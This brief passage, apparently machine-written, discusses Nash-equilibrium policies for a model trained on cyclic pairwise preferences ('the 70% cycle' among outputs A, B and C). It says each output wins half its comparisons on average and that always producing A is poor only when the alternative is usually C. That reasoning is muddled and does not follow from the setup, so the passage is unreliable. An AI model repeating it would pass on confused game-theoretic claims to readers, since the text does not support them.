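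The Nash policy also protects against an opponent that a deployed model may never face. In the 70% cycle, each output wins, on average, half of its comparisons with the other two, so always producing A is a poor choice only when the alternative is usually C.
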